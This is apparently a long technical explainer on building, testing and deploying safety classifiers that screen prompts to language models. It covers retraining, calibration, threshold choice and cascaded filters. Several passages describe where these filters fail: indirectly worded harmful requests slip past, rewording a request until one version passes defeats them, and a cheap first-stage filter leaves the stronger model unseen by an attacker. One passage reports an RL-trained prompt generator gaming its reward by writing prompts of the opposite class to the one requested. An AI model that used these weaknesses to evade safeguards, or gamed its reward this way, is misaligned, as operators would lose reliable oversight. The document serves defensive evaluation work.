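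OR-Bench prompts mention harmful subjects in mostly indirect wording, and all of them were labeled "safe". Most of the harmful training requests were direct or blunt. The guard could therefore fit the data by treating indirect requests about harmful subjects as safe. This worsened its existing bias against flagging indirect requests.

Adding OR-Bench to the version with reworded harmful and harmless prompts did less obvious damage. Recall on the test requests rose slightly, from 89% to 91%, and false alarms on XSTest fell by one point. But recall on the outside tests dropped back to the untouched guard's 44%, and on persuasion prompts it fell from 36% to 4%. A developer who looked only at the held-out requests would have chosen this version. (Karne's figures for its false alarms on indirect harmless prompts also disagree, with 2.1% in one table and 1.6% in another.)

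Both versions with OR-Bench trained for twice as many steps as the versions without it. But the version with distillation trained for just as long and kept most of the gains on the outside tests, so the content of the hard negatives is a more likely cause than the length of training.

### Why each style needs both labels

Karne concludes that a style of wording becomes a shortcut if it appears under only one label. This rule accounts for most of his results. Indirect wording and violent words both caused false alarms when they were always labeled unsafe. The rule also fits the refusal shortcut that Feng and colleagues found in guards for responses, since almost every refusal in the training data was labeled harmless.

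But the rule does not fully explain the second OR-Bench result. In that version, indirect wording appeared in unsafe requests, reworded harmless prompts and OR-Bench prompts, so it had both safe and unsafe labels. The guard still caught the test requests but missed nearly all the persuasion prompts. It may have learned to distinguish the indirect wording in Karne's rewrites from the wording in OR-Bench, and then treated persuasion prompts like OR-Bench prompts. If so, "indirect" is too broad a category, and a developer needs safe and unsafe examples of each kind of indirect wording that users are likely to write.

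### Matched negatives and distillation

The remaining problem was false alarms on harmless prompts with violent words. Karne tried to reduce them with 450 safe requests that contain such words, each in three wordings. Under the rule, this should help because the words now appear under both labels and at every level of directness.

It reduced false alarms on XSTest from 9.4% to 6.8%, still far above the 0.4% of the guard before retraining. Using 1,500 of these requests instead of 450 lowered the rate only to 6.7%. Examples with both labels may be necessary to keep the guard from learning a shortcut, but here they were not enough to restore its original accuracy.

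Karne therefore added a distillation term to the loss. Distillation trains one model to match another model's output probabilities, and here the model to match is the untouched guard. For each harmless prompt, the loss becomes

L = −ln p(safe) + w × Σ s_k (ln s_k − ln t_k)

The sum runs over Qwen3Guard's three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. The retrained guard gives label k the probability s_k, and the untouched guard gives it t_k. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two guards' probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The developer chooses the weight w, which Karne set to 1.

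Suppose the guard model, before retraining, gives a harmless prompt probabilities of 0.98 for safe, 0.01 for unsafe and 0.01 for controversial. During retraining, these change to 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The ordinary loss is 0.69, and the distillation term adds 1.57. The added term makes the prompt affect the weight updates much more, moving its probabilities back toward their original values. Harmful prompts have no distillation term, so retraining can raise their unsafe scores without this penalty.

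With this term, false alarms on XSTest fell from 6.8% to 4.8%, and recall on the answered indirect requests stayed at 88%. Weights between 0.3 and 10 gave similar results. But XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so the total improvement from 9.4% to 4.8% amounts to about 12 prompts, and the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap (6.3% to 13.1% and 2.6% to 7.5%).

The change raised recall on the three outside test sets of real and adversarial prompts from 69% to 74%, but lowered it on the outside test of persuasion prompts from 36% to 23%. An operator has to decide which kind of prompt matters more.

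Matched negatives also cannot replace ordinary harmless prompts. When Karne trained a version whose harmless training prompts all came from the set with violent words, it gave 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a score close to 1. To keep false alarms on ordinary prompts at 1%, he had to raise the threshold to 0.9995. Recall then fell to 40% on the answered requests and 18% on the outside tests.

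### The same experiment on Llama Guard 3

Karne repeated the main steps on Llama Guard 3, and the pattern was the same, with larger side effects.

| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught, % | Indirect harmless prompts flagged, % | XSTest prompts flagged, % | Recall, outside tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 30 |
| Original wordings | 41 | 0.1 | 37.3 | 36 |
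| Three wordings of harmful requests | 99 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 59 |
| Three wordings of harmful and harmless requests | 91 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 44 |
| Three wordings of both, harmless requests with harm words, distillation | 90 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 48 |

Two guards from different developers responded in the same way, which is good evidence for the general pattern, but the size of the side effects depends on the guard. A 13.3% false positive rate on harmless prompts with violent words may be too high for a general chatbot, even though only 1.0% of ordinary prompts triggered a false alarm.

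### How much retraining adds

Lowering the threshold also raises recall and needs no new data. Karne tested the original guard at several thresholds, so the two methods can be compared.

| Qwen3Guard version | Ordinary prompts flagged, % | Answered indirect requests caught, % | XSTest prompts flagged, % | Recall, outside tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1 | 24 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Untouched | 2 | 45 | 1.6 | 53 |
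| Untouched | 5 | 62 | 8.0 | 62 |
| Untouched | 10 | 68 | 11.2 | 65 |
| Three wordings of both | 1 | 89 | 9.4 | 55 |
| With matched negatives and distillation | 1 | 88 | 4.8 | 52 |

Retraining is clearly better for the kind of rewording in the training data. Karne writes that the guard that wasn't retrained needs a false positive rate of 5% to 10% to match the retrained guards' recall, but in his results it catches only 68% of the answered indirect requests even at 10%.

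The advantage is much smaller on the outside tests. There, the original guard at a 2% false positive rate has about the same recall as the guard retrained with distillation at 1%, and it flags fewer XSTest prompts. For other kinds of misses, retraining therefore prevented roughly one false alarm per hundred ordinary prompts but added some on prompts with violent words. Fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts can still be worthwhile for an operator with heavy traffic.

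These results also depend on where the harmless prompts come from. Karne used WildChat for the harmless training prompts, the prompts for setting the threshold and most of the prompts for measuring false alarms. In an earlier attempt, he trained on harmless prompts from OpenAssistant, another collection of conversations. Every retrained guard needed a threshold above 0.99 to keep false alarms on WildChat at 1%, and the one trained on the original wordings did worse than the guard before retraining. An operator should therefore take harmless prompts from its own traffic, reword them and keep some for setting the threshold. Karne also recommends rewording the requests that a guard will receive in use.

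### A safe counterpart for each kind of harm

Karne's harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in style but mostly not in topic. Astroware AI matched topics too, pairing each kind of harm with a safe counterpart that uses much of the same vocabulary for a legitimate purpose. Arson, for example, is paired with fire investigation, which shares words such as "accelerant".

*HaloGuard 1.0* lists nine legitimate purposes, including legal, historical, journalistic and clinical ones. Each counterpart refers to four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or incidents, so it resembles what a lawyer or reporter might ask. The developers checked these references with a search tool and corrected errors in about 3% of them. Their build program reports an error if any kind of harm lacks a counterpart.

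A guard could still learn that legal or journalistic language makes a request safe, even though people with harmful aims can use such language too. To prevent this, the developers apply the same disguises, such as role-play or a claim of authority, and the same unusual formats and encodings to both safe and unsafe prompts. This applies the rule about both labels to presentation, and the company reached it independently of Karne, whose paper appeared later.

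The developers also distinguish two kinds of false alarm, and use different harmless training prompts to reduce each. A boundary false alarm is a wrong flag on a harmless prompt whose topic is close to a kind of harm, such as a question about treating eating disorders. The safe counterparts target these. A baseline false alarm is a wrong flag on an ordinary prompt, perhaps because of an aggressive tone or odd formatting. For these, the data includes ordinary requests on topics such as programming, health and daily life.

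| HaloGuard training, validation and test data | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, close to a kind of harm | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Harmless, everyday | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Nearly half of the data thus consists of prompts similar in topic to OR-Bench's hard negatives, yet the finished models still catch most unsafe prompts in benchmark tests, so hard negatives are not harmful in themselves. The difference is probably that Astroware AI pairs them with harmful prompts that use the same vocabulary and similar styles, whereas Karne added OR-Bench prompts without matching unsafe ones.

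The benchmark scores are only indirect evidence that the pairs help, because the scores reflect everything about the models, including more than a million training prompts. A direct test would be to train one model with the safe counterparts and another with the same number of unrelated harmless prompts. The HaloGuard report gives the 4B model a false positive rate of 3.5% in its summary but 4.7% in a table. The 0.8B model's rate is 4.3%, so it is unclear whether the larger model handles harmless prompts better or worse.

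### Generating prompts that the classifier gets wrong

Collecting and rewording misses by hand is slow, so some developers train a second model to write difficult prompts. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple did this for a classifier with 300 million weights. They trained the classifier on three public datasets and computed its loss on every training prompt. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable labelling errors, then kept the remaining prompts whose loss was above average. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on these difficult prompts, used it to write 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier on those.

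Like the filters for disputed labels, the discarding step can remove difficult prompts along with mislabelled ones. A developer who wants to fix misses therefore needs someone to check the labels of the highest-loss prompts before deleting them.

The table compares the classifier before and after training on the new prompts. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve and does not depend on the threshold.

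| Test set | F1 before, % | F1 after, % | AUPR before, % | AUPR after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 81.8 | 84.8 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.5 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| ToxicChat | 68.6 | 57.2 | 73.7 | 78.3 |

On ToxicChat, F1 fell by 11 points while AUPR rose by almost 5. The classifier had become better at ranking toxic prompts above harmless ones, but its scores had probably shifted so that the old threshold no longer worked well. Resetting the threshold might have raised F1 above its original value. On HarmBench, F1 rose from 83.9% to 87.4%. Because HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, precision is always 100% and false alarms can't be measured. The F1 gain therefore corresponds to a rise in recall from about 72% to 78%.

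Ilin and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. They used the classifier's loss on each generated prompt as the reward. The generator soon learned to increase this loss by writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. Because each prompt was labeled with the requested class, a correct classification could count as an error. The classifier was then trained on these wrong labels. After two rounds, its F1 on ToxicChat was 47.0% and its AUPR was 69.4%, both lower than before it was trained on any generated prompts.

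This problem comes from the reward, so a different reward could avoid it, such as one the generator earns only if a separate judge confirms the label. But Ilin and colleagues found that the gains largely ended after one round even without reinforcement learning.

Their other experiments suggest that choosing the right synthetic prompts matters more than producing many. F1 on ToxicChat was 58.9% with 100,000 additional synthetic prompts and 55.4% with a million. When they used prompts generated from ToxicChat and kept only those whose internal vectors resembled those of real ToxicChat prompts, F1 rose from 55% to 77%. This filter makes the training data more like ToxicChat, so the gain may not carry over to prompts from other sources. A developer could compare synthetic prompts with the operator's own traffic instead, but the filter might then discard unusual prompts of the kind the classifier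 tends to miss.

### Fine-tuning an existing guard on harmless data

An operator may also want to adapt a released guard to a field such as medicine or law. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that this can destroy a guard's ability to detect harm, even if the new data is entirely harmless. They fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers. The training was short and ordinary, with three passes over the data using LoRA at a rank of 8.

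The researchers then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for refusal words. They also measured how well the guard's internal vectors separated harmful from harmless prompts, dividing the distance between the two groups' average vectors by the spread within each group.

| Guard model | Outputs with a refusal, before, % | After, % | Separation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
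| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B) | 85 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 35 | 5 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 5 | 15 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Refusal rate is a poor measure of classification because a guard is meant to output a label, not to refuse. Hossain and colleagues rely on it when they describe the result for Granite Guardian as a complete collapse. Before fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 "refused" only 5% of their harmful prompts, although it flagged 94% of the blunt requests in Karne's tests. Its refusal rate tripled after the fine-tuning that supposedly damaged it. Hossain and colleagues do not report how many unsafe prompts each guard labelled unsafe before and after fine-tuning, so their study does not show how recall changed.

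A second test has the same weakness. The researchers gave WildGuard harmful prompts from four benchmarks and had Llama Guard 3 judge its output. The share of outputs that it judged harmful rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, which suggests that WildGuard had begun to respond to prompts like a chatbot. But a normal filter uses only the guard's verdict and never shows its text to the user.

The internal measurements are more relevant, but they are mixed. Separation fell by about a quarter in Llama Guard 3 and rose slightly in WildGuard. In Granite Guardian, every measure of separation and of similarity to the original model was exactly zero. A numerical failure that turned all the vectors into zeros would produce the same values, so other researchers should repeat this run before treating it as typical.

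The study still identifies a real risk in training a guard on Alpaca. Alpaca's answers are ordinary text, so the guard learns to answer prompts instead of labelling them. After fine-tuning, every output from Granite Guardian was neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, and a system that expects a label might let through prompts that produce such outputs. An operator can avoid this particular problem by training the guard only on labelled prompts in its usual output format.

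If every training prompt is labelled "safe", the model can reduce its loss by lowering the score of every prompt, because there are no unsafe examples to keep the scores of unsafe prompts high. The training data for a medical guard should therefore include unsafe medical requests and some of the general unsafe prompts that the guard already catches.

Hossain and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the loss:

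total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty measures how far the guard's internal vectors for a set of harmful and harmless prompts have moved from where they started. It counts only movement along 32 directions per layer, chosen mainly to capture the difference between the two groups. The weight λ increases when the new task and the penalty pull the model in opposite directions. With the penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate after fine-tuning was 75% and its separation was 0.55. But the researchers measured separation on the same small set of prompts that the penalty uses, so the recovery may be weaker on other prompts.

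Karne's distillation term is simpler and serves a similar purpose. It keeps the untouched guard's verdicts on harmless prompts, and Karne measured how many prompts the guard flags, which an operator needs to know. To protect recall while adapting a guard to a new field, a developer could apply the same term to unsafe prompts that the untouched guard already labels correctly, though Karne did not test this.

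## Setting the threshold and deciding whether to deploy

After the last round of training, the operator has to choose the score at which the filter flags a prompt and decide whether the filter is good enough to deploy. The operator can't make either decision from test results alone, because unsafe prompts are much rarer in real traffic than in most test sets.

### From a test result to a traffic forecast

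Suppose the earlier classifier, with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 2%, screens a million prompts, of which 1% are unsafe. It flags 7,000 of the 10,000 unsafe prompts and passes the other 3,000. It also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 safe prompts. Only 7,000 of its 26,800 flags, or 26%, are correct.

On the test set, 86% of the prompts this classifier flagged were in fact unsafe. That figure depends on how many of the prompts are unsafe, which was 15% in the test set. The table shows the forecast for a million prompts as that percentage changes.

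| Unsafe share of traffic | Unsafe prompts passed | Safe prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 45,000 | 17,000 | 86% |
| 5% | 15,000 | 19,000 | 65% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 19,800 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 19,980 | 3.4% |

As unsafe prompts become rarer, the number of correct flags falls in proportion, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. When 1% of prompts are unsafe, an operator who blocks every flagged prompt blocks more harmless prompts than unsafe ones.

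The forecast assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in traffic as in the test, which can be very wrong. In *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026), the model card of a small encoder that detects jailbreaks, NeuralTrust reports setting the threshold so that the encoder flagged at most 1% of the harmless prompts in the validation data. At that threshold, the encoder flagged between 9.4% and 83.4% of the harmless prompts in five outside datasets. Some of these datasets are deliberately difficult, but even the lowest rate would mean about 93,000 false alarms per million prompts instead of 9,900. NeuralTrust advises operators to reset the threshold on their own traffic.

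### How much a small test can tell

Recall for a rare category of harm often rests on very few prompts. If a test contains 20 threats and the classifier catches 18, its measured recall is 90%. A Wilson interval gives the range of true values that fit such a result. For a measured share p of n prompts, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Unsafe prompts caught | Measured recall | 95% interval |
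|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

The classifier caught 18 of 20 threats, so it could miss about 30 to 300 of the next 1,000. Even if it had caught all 20, its miss rate could still be 16%.

Published results can be just as uncertain. *slm-threat-detection-v1* (v1adam, 2026) describes a 0.6B classifier that sorts prompts into benign, sensitive (containing confidential data) and jailbreak. Its overall recall is 81%, but it caught 95.0% of the sensitive prompts and only 67.5% of the jailbreaks. Those two rates come from 40 prompts each, and their intervals are 83% to 99% and 52% to 80%. The intervals don't overlap, so the classifier probably does miss more jailbreaks than sensitive prompts. The 10% false positive rate is less useful because it comes from only four false alarms among 40 harmless prompts. Its interval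 is 4% to 23%, or roughly 40,000 to 230,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but three rewordings of one request are not, since a classifier that misses one is more likely to miss the others. Karne therefore used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test results with replacement and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the outcomes. He sampled whole requests, with all their wordings, rather than single prompts.

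None of these intervals accounts for the difference between test prompts and real ones. A test with 10,000 bluntly worded prompts would give a very narrow interval for recall, but recall on indirect requests would be lower than that interval.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the prompts that score about 0.9, around 90% should be unsafe. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into groups by the model's confidence, which is the probability of the label it chose, and compute

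ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where group m contains n_m of the N verdicts. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80% of them right, and gives 20 with a confidence of 0.60 and gets 60% right. Only the first group is off, by 15 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 15, or 12 points.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models, six of which classify prompts. The table shows results for four of those six on seven sets of prompts, before and after two attempts to correct the scores.

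| Guard model | Average ECE, % | Range across datasets, % | With temperature scaling, % | With contextual calibration, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 9.0 to 68.1 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive version | 22.0 | 8.2 to 59.4 | 21.7 | 21.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 7.6 to 33.4 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 4.4 to 33.8 | 14.0 | 24.1 |

Liu and colleagues consider a calibration error above 10% poor, and every guard model they tested averaged at least 10%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%, far more often than their accuracy justified.

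Guards can also be underconfident. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong. If both figures cover the same prompts, overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE, and the rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

Temperature scaling divides the difference between the two raw scores by a constant T before converting it into a probability. With T at 3, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.82. Contextual calibration measures how the guard scores a blank input and corrects for that bias. Neither method helped much on prompts, and contextual calibration made WildGuard considerably worse.

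Temperature scaling worked much better in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), where it reduced the ECE of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The two studies tested different models, but they also chose T on different data. Hu chose it on half of a pooled set of test items and measured the ECE on the other half, while Liu and colleagues chose it on XSTest and applied it to every other dataset. An operator is therefore more likely to succeed if it chooses T on labelled prompts from its own traffic.

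An unfamiliar input format can also worsen calibration. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one format it hadn't been trained on. Their own training method adds a penalty that is larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence, because an operator can send an unsure verdict to a reviewer. The full method lowered the ECE of their 0.6B model by an average of 35 points across three unfamiliar formats.

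A better-calibrated classifier doesn't necessarily detect more unsafe prompts. Temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't help a classifier rank unsafe prompts above safe ones. Of the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

### Correcting for the share of unsafe prompts

Even a classifier with perfect calibration on its training data gives misleading scores if unsafe prompts are rarer in traffic. The correction is easiest with odds, the probability of unsafe divided by the probability of safe:

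odds in traffic = odds from the score × (unsafe-to-safe ratio in traffic / unsafe-to-safe ratio in training)

In the training data that Alderete and colleagues used, 59.1% of the prompts were unsafe, a ratio of 1.445. At 1% unsafe, the ratio in traffic is 0.0101. A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, so the odds in traffic are

9 × 0.0101 / 1.445 = 0.063

In this traffic, a prompt with a score of 0.90 would have only about a 0.06 probability of being unsafe. The probability would reach 0.5 at a score of 0.993.

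The correction changes what the scores mean but not their order. It also assumes that traffic contains the same kinds of safe and unsafe prompts as the training data, with a smaller share of unsafe ones. If users word unsafe requests more indirectly than the training data does, many of those requests will score low, and adjusting for how common unsafe prompts are won't identify them.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

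Let C_FN be the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. If a prompt is unsafe with probability p, passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for the probability that a prompt in traffic is unsafe is 1/51, or about 0.02. With the class balances above, this corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.74. If both errors are equally bad, the uncorrected threshold is 0.993.

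An operator can use the same reasoning to decide whether a filter is worth having. In the forecast for 1% unsafe traffic, the classifier catches 7,000 unsafe prompts and raises 19,800 false alarms. Even before counting the cost of running it, the filter is better than none only if a miss is at least 2.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 0.1% of the traffic is unsafe, a miss has to be about 29 times as harmful.

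Hu compares the six general-purpose models with a similar formula, in which a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs λ:

cost per prompt = (1 − unsafe share) × false positive rate + unsafe share × λ × miss rate

With 1% unsafe content and a missed unsafe prompt weighted 10 times as heavily as a false positive (λ = 10), OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error, 0.15 per prompt, although it misses more than half of the harmful items. Hu leaves out the option of having no filter, which would have a weighted error of only 0.10, so the best model in such a comparison may be worse than no filter. OLMo's false positive rate of 9.8% comes from benchmarks with many deliberately confusing harmless items, so it might do better on ordinary traffic.

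The threshold formula works only if the scores are calibrated on the operator's traffic, and most guards' scores are not. The problem is greater when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.0001, and checking that one in 10,000 prompts with this score is unsafe would take tens of thousands of labels.

The harm from an error also varies from prompt to prompt. A missed request for help with a weapon can do more damage than a missed insult, and a miss does little harm if the main model refuses the request anyway. A false alarm does more harm once reviewers have more flags than they can read. Someone who wants a harmful answer can reword a request until one version passes. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it underestimates the harm caused by a weakness in the filter.

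### Limiting false alarms instead

Many developers avoid these problems by fixing the false positive rate. They score a large sample of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. This does not require calibrated scores or an estimate of how much harm a miss would do. If the sample has 1,000 prompts, the actual false positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%.

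The sample used to set the threshold must contain no unsafe prompts. If 1% of the traffic is unsafe and most of those prompts score highest, a threshold that flags 1% of unfiltered traffic flags mostly unsafe prompts. The true false positive rate is then far below 1%, and the classifier misses unsafe prompts that a lower threshold would catch. Reviewers should check the highest-scoring prompts in the sample and remove the unsafe ones.

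The right threshold also depends on where the sample of harmless prompts comes from. Karne set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless WildChat prompts, but they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. When he reset the thresholds to flag 1% of LMSYS prompts, recall fell. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, WildGuard let 258 through instead of 177, and Qwen3Guard let 330 through instead of 245. A published recall at a 1% false positive rate therefore applies only to the kind of traffic used to set the threshold.

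Some guards also have few usable thresholds. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard are bunched so close to 1 that thresholds meant to flag 5% and 10% of ordinary prompts flagged 4.0% and 7.2%.

### A release test with limits fixed beforehand

An operator should write down the limits before the test begins, because one who sees the results first can usually find a reason to accept them. The limits below are examples for a filter that blocks prompts outright. A real operator would set its own based on the consequences of errors in its service.

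| Test | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Recall in each category of harm | At least 88 of 100 unsafe prompts caught, so that the 95% interval starts at 80% |
| Recall on indirect wording, long prompts and each language | The same |
| False alarms on the operator's own traffic | At most 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts flagged |
| False alarms on harmless prompts that look harmful | At most 5% |
| Outside datasets | Recall at most 10 points below the base test, at the same threshold |
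| Silent trial | Share of prompts flagged within half a point of the forecast |

Separate limits for recall and false alarms keep a gain in one from hiding a loss in the other. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) sets both a minimum recall and a maximum share of harmless items blocked. On the larger of two test sets, a fine-tuned safety classifier failed this standard in four of five training runs because it blocked too many harmless items. After the researchers added a probe and readjusted the system on 300 newly labelled items, all five runs passed. A developer who had trained once and looked only at recall would probably have released a classifier that broke the false-alarm limit.

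Outside datasets are a fair test only if the developer doesn't retune the threshold for them. *Baszta* (2026) tests a Polish safety classifier with 124 million weights on five outside datasets at the threshold intended for use, after removing every text that also appeared in the training data. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset would give better results, but an operator can't do that with live traffic because nobody knows which dataset a new prompt resembles.

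The outside test also has to come last. Jeon and colleagues used theirs only after they had finished choosing between models. If a classifier fails and the developer retrains it until it passes the same test, the test has become part of the training process, and the developer needs new prompts to test the next version.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the classifier scores live prompts, but the system does not act on the results. Users notice nothing, and the operator can compare the share of flagged prompts with the forecast, which is 2.7% for the example classifier. Suppose the share is 6% instead, and reviewers who check a sample of the flags find that 12% of them are right. False alarms then make up 5.3% of all prompts, so the false positive rate is more than twice the rate measured in the test.

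Recall is harder to check because the misses are hidden among the prompts that passed. In the forecast, 973,200 prompts pass and 3,000 of them are unsafe, about one in 324. Reviewers who read 1,000 of these prompts at random would expect to find three unsafe ones. If they found none, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 2,900 misses, which is nearly as many as the forecast predicts.

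Reviewers can find more misses per hour by reading extra prompts with scores just below the threshold. The operator then estimates the total for each range of scores separately:

| Passed prompts | Number | Unsafe in the reviewed sample | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the threshold | 20,000 | 50 of 500 | 2,000 |
| Lower scores | 953,200 | 1 of 1,000 | about 950 |

The first estimate in this made-up example is fairly reliable. The second could be anything from about 170 to 5,400, because it depends on a single prompt. Many of the indirect requests in Karne's study would be in this group, so an operator shouldn't review only the borderline scores. The operator can also plant known unsafe requests with indirect wording in the trial and count how many the filter flags.

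A silent trial blocks nothing, so nobody has a reason to look for wordings that get past the filter. More reviewing can't fill this gap. It takes a separate test in which people try to get past the filter, and many published results don't include one. For example, v1adam reports that nobody has tested the 0.6B classifier against attackers who adapt to it.

### Retesting after changes

The filter needs a new test whenever its weights, threshold, policy text or limit on prompt length changes. It also needs one when the main model changes, because the new model may answer requests that the old one refused.

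Traffic can also change while the system stays the same. A sudden rise in the share of flagged prompts may come from an attack, a new group of users or a news story, and reviewers have to read some of the flagged prompts to find out which. A stable share doesn't prove that recall is stable. If users switch from blunt to indirect requests, the filter flags fewer prompts and misses more, which may look like an improvement. Reviewing a small random sample of passed prompts every week is the only direct check for misses, and pooling the samples over several months can narrow the confidence interval.

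### Jobs for a classifier that fails the test

A classifier that is too weak to block prompts by itself can still save a larger model work. In a two-stage filter, the small classifier runs at a low threshold and clears the prompts that are almost certainly safe. A larger model judges the rest. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost per prompt as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

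where f is the share of harmless prompts that go on to the second stage. They leave out harmful prompts because these are a negligible share of traffic. If the first stage costs 2% as much as the second and sends on 10% of the prompts, the total is 12% of the cost of having the larger model check everything.

Suppose the first stage, at its low threshold, flags 95% of unsafe prompts and 10% of safe ones. The larger model then flags 90% of the unsafe prompts it receives and 5% of the safe ones. The table compares this two-stage setup with the original classifier on a million prompts, 1% of them unsafe.

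| | Small classifier alone | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts caught | 7,000 | 8,550 |
| Unsafe prompts passed | 3,000 | 1,450 |
| Safe prompts flagged | 19,800 | 4,950 |
| Prompts checked by the larger model | 0 | 108,500 |

In Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, the best first stages cut computation by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance. Some two-stage filters did slightly better than the large model alone. The researchers think this is because the two models made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more false alarms than correct flags.

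In this arrangement, the larger model never receives the prompts that the first stage clears, so an attacker has to fool only the weaker model. Even without an attacker, the system's recall can't exceed the first stage's, and the first stage is likely to miss indirectly worded requests, which are where a larger model might help. Llama Guard 3 would be a poor first stage because, even at a 10% false positive rate, it misses most of the indirect requests that Gemma answers. An operator can monitor the problem by also sending a random sample of cleared prompts to the larger model.

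An operator can also use a weak classifier to route prompts instead of refusing them. The 0.6B classifier from v1adam keeps prompts with suspected confidential data on the operator's own machine and sends only benign ones to an outside language model. Its low recall on jailbreaks matters less there, because jailbreaks contain nothing confidential. When it flags a benign prompt by mistake, the user loses the outside model's help, which is often a smaller loss than a refusal. However, the classifier takes about 3.2 seconds per prompt on an ordinary processor.

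An operator can also let the classifier decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. When Hu removed the half of the items on which each general-purpose model was least confident, the average error rate on the remaining items fell from 26% to 15%. The benefit depends on whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but for OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7%. An operator that receives a million prompts a day could not have people review half of them, so it would have to settle for a much smaller share and a smaller gain. Reviewers would also never see the unsafe prompts that the model confidently labels safe.

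### Why adding more classifiers helps so little

An operator with several weak classifiers might run them all and flag a prompt if any of them flags it. Karne tested this with seven classifiers: four guard models, two probes on Gemma's internal vectors, and Latent Guard, which compares those vectors with typical harmful and harmless ones. He again counted how many got through of the 344 requests that Gemma answers only when they are worded more softly.

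| Combination | False positive rate | Let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, each at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, sharing a 1% limit | 1% | 163 |
| All seven, sharing a 1% limit | 1% | 184 |

When guards may flag at most 1% of ordinary prompts, the best pair lets through more unsafe requests than the best single guard, and all seven together let through even more. Without that limit, the pair lets through 108 requests instead of 153, but it flags almost twice as many ordinary prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone does nearly as well if it is allowed to flag that many.

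Different classifiers mostly raise false alarms on different prompts, so using them together produces more false alarms. Any two of the seven, each set to a 1% false positive rate, together flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of ordinary prompts. To keep the total at 1%, the operator has to raise every threshold, and each classifier then catches fewer unsafe prompts. This is a problem for a guard such as Qwen3Guard, which at a 0.1% false positive rate caught none of the 344 requests in the wordings that Gemma answered.

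The misses overlap much more. If two classifiers missed requests independently, the number that both let through would be

344 × (a / 344) × (b / 344)

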